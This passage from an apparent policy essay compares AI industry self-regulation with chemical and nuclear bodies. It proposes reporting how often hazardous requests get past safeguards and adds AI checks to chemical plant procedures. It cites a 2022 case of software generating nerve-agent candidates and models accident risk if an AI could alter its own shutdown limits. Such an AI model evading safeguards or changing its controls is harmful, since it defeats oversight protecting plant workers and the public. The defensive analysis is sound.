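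King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the US nuclear operators' safety body. By 2000, the Institute had twice given the government regulator its assessment of a member, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King later concluded that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, together with impartial checks. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would be much stronger if it could report serious failures to a regulator with the power to stop a model's release.

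AI also lacks the data that made these studies possible. US law required both members and non-members to report toxic releases in the same format, and to report serious accidents. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. Mass-casualty attacks with AI are too rare to compare between companies, so researchers would have to use earlier warning signs. Governments could require every large developer to publish the share of hazardous test requests that get past its safeguards, how many banned users return, and how long repairs take. If only companies in a voluntary code published these numbers, nobody could tell whether the code had made a difference.

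### What a chemical company should add

A chemical company that uses AI doesn't need a separate safety system. It can add AI to the procedures that RCMS already requires.

| Existing procedure | What to add for AI |
|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | A list of every AI system in use and the equipment and data it can reach, with an assessment of both wrong advice and deliberate misuse |
| Control of changes | A review whenever the model, its safeguards or its connected tools change, including a repeat of the company's own test questions |
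| Site security | Rules on which documents staff may give to an outside model, with special care over site layouts and known weak points |
| Choice of suppliers | Questions to the AI developer about its chemical tests, its false positives and how it announces changes |
| Sales | Approval by a trained person, never by an AI sales agent alone, for chemicals that someone could turn into weapons, drugs or explosives |
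| Incident investigation | Records of dangerous or badly wrong answers as near misses, even if nobody acted on them, and a report to the developer |
| Training | Instructions on what to do when a model refuses a safety question, and access to safety data sheets that doesn't depend on AI |

Companies that run their own molecule-design models need to go further, because they have some of the responsibilities of an AI developer. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US drug company, reported that their software had generated about 40,000 potentially toxic molecules in less than six hours, including known nerve agents. The researchers made none of the molecules. A company with such a tool should limit who can use it, keep logs, and check proposed molecules against the treaty schedules and for signs of extreme toxicity before anyone orders ingredients. It should also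 protect dangerous results as it does its other security secrets.

The Department of Homeland Security suggested in 2024 that biological laboratories consider appointing an official to "safeguard the digital-to-physical frontier", FedScoop reported. A chemical company also needs someone in charge of this, because its IT department may understand the model but not the reactor.

If a model advises on running a plant, the plant also needs a shutdown system that works independently of the model. Suppose the model makes 1,000 recommendations a year and 1% are dangerous. If operators catch 90% of those ten, one gets through each year. If the shutdown system fails once in 100 times, the plant will have an average of one accident a century. But operators may check less carefully as they come to trust the model. If they catch only half of the dangerous recommendations, the average rises to one accident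 every 20 years. If the model can also change the shutdown limits, or feeds the shutdown system the same faulty data, the two can fail together and the plant could have several accidents a year.
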